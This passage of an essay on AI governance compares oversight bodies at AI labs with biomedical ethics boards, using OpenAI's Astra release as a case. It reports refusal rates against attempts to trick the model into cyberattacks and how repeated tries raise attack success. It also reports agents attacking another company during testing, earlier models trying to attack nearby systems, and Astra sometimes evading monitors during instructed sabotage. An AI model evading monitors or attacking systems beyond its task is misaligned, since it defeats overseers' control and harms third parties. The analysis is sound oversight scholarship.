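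A second difference is that a drug trial measures an outcome agreed on in advance, such as deaths. AI labs have moved partway toward this. A model reaches OpenAI's critical level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. Experts can test for these abilities, though they may disagree about how many systems count as "many."

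It is much harder to say which safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the previous model, but OpenAI did not give a pass mark. If every attempt had the same 8.5% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who tried 20 times would get past the refusals about 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as software that detects misuse. The test results do not settle whether all this is enough, so someone still has to decide.

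OpenAI has a clear stopping rule for a narrower problem. Its monitoring system alerts staff if a model seems to have crossed an important security boundary during training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The comparison with drugs fails most badly on timing. An experimental drug does little harm before somebody takes it, but an AI agent can attack another company while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did. Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks mostly did not cover risks from labs' own use of models before release. An ethics board that reviewed only releases, like an IRB reviewing a trial before the first volunteer arrives, would therefore miss much of the danger.

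The people at risk are also different. Advanced Cell Technology's ethicists could protect egg donors by improving a consent form, which was one of their most useful tools. An AI lab's oversight body cannot do the same for a hospital if a model attacks its computers, because the hospital never agreed to take part. Independent oversight is therefore more necessary, since the people at risk cannot protect themselves by refusing.

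The disagreements in the two fields also require different experts. People who argued about Geron's research mostly knew what would happen to the embryos and disagreed about whether it was right. Few people think an AI model should help criminals attack hospitals, so a dispute about releasing one is more likely to concern whether its safeguards will work. An advisory body made up mainly of ethicists could not settle that question, but it could help decide how much risk to accept and who should bear it.

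Money probably makes advisers weaker at labs, but the evidence is less clear. A lab's investors have billions of dollars at stake and may worry that a rival will release a similar model first. But a rich lab can also afford to wait. OpenAI said its new security work caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Advanced Cell Technology had far less money and apparently waited for its ethicists anyway.

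### A model in the highest risk class

OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after finding that the model might belong in its highest class of cyber risk. The company announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the critical level. It confirmed the rating on September 1, judged its safeguards sufficient, and released the model two days later. None of its public announcements on August 7 and 18 or September 1 and 3 mentions its directors or their Safety and Security Committee, so they do not show what part the committee played.

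The table gives four bodies roughly the powers of their real counterparts.

| Body | What it would know, and when | What it could do | What it could publish, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board of a stem cell company | Whatever managers chose to share, either in the first days or just before release | Advise, or threaten to criticise the lab | Its opinion at any time, but no confidential data |
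| Panel like Axon's | The test results from the start, if the lab kept its promise to consult | Vote, design safeguards, or threaten to resign | A resignation statement at once; a full report after release |
| Trust that elects directors | The lab's reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, before release | Press the directors it chose, or replace them | Possibly a statement, but it has no known duty to make one |
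| Board committee with an auditor | The test results within days, and the auditor's findings when ready | Demand better safeguards or halt the release | Its decision, if it wished to |

In its early years, Advanced Cell Technology's board might have used the four weeks to write conditions on who would get the model first and how the lab should warn software makers about the flaws the model had found. In 2006, the same board would probably have received a nearly finished safety report and had time only to correct the wording. It would have lacked the expertise in both periods to judge whether the lab's tests were hard enough.

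Axon's panel spent a year on the Taser drone and would have had less than a tenth of that time here. It could still have asked OpenAI to leave months between the stages of Astra's release. OpenAI first offered the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A threat to resign would also have been stronger because OpenAI had already announced the risk rating, so panel members could have explained their objection without revealing a secret.

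The trust could legally replace directors before the release, but it would be unlikely to do something so drastic in four weeks over one model. It would have more influence if it had already chosen directors who were willing to say no. Removing directors after a bad release might affect the next model but could not undo any attacks. The lab could withdraw a model that ran on its own computers, but not one that people had already downloaded.

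Only the committee could stop the release outright, and it would need good evidence to justify doing so. OpenAI's evidence on Astra was mixed. In tests that gave models an incentive to attack nearby systems instead of solving a hard task, the previous model tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to carry out sabotage. The public learned this on release day, when the model was already available. A committee that had learned it two weeks earlier could reasonably have approved the release or asked for more work.

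The members of OpenAI's committee work part-time, and the committee also oversees less dramatic problems, such as chatbots that harm people's mental health, as its chair, Zico Kolter, said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025). So the committee would depend heavily on the auditor. An outside firm hired on the day of the test results would hardly have time to learn how the lab worked. Internal auditors who already knew the lab could quickly check something specific, such as whether the monitoring covered every test. OpenAI admitted in August that, before the attack on Hugging Face, it had not monitored all the training and testing in which models could use tools. An auditor might have found that gap months earlier.

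The lab could also use outside testers, who might notice things the four bodies would miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a private testing group. Outside testers can give a committee evidence that managers did not produce, but they have no power over the release, and the system card came out only on release day.

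All four bodies would also be responding to a test result, and a lab has to run a model to test it. OpenAI now requires an evaluation before staff use Astra and similar models internally, and the result can block that use. A board committee could go further and require its approval before the lab first uses a powerful model internally. Its members would have to decide earlier and more often, with less evidence about what the model could do, but they would decide before it could attack anyone.
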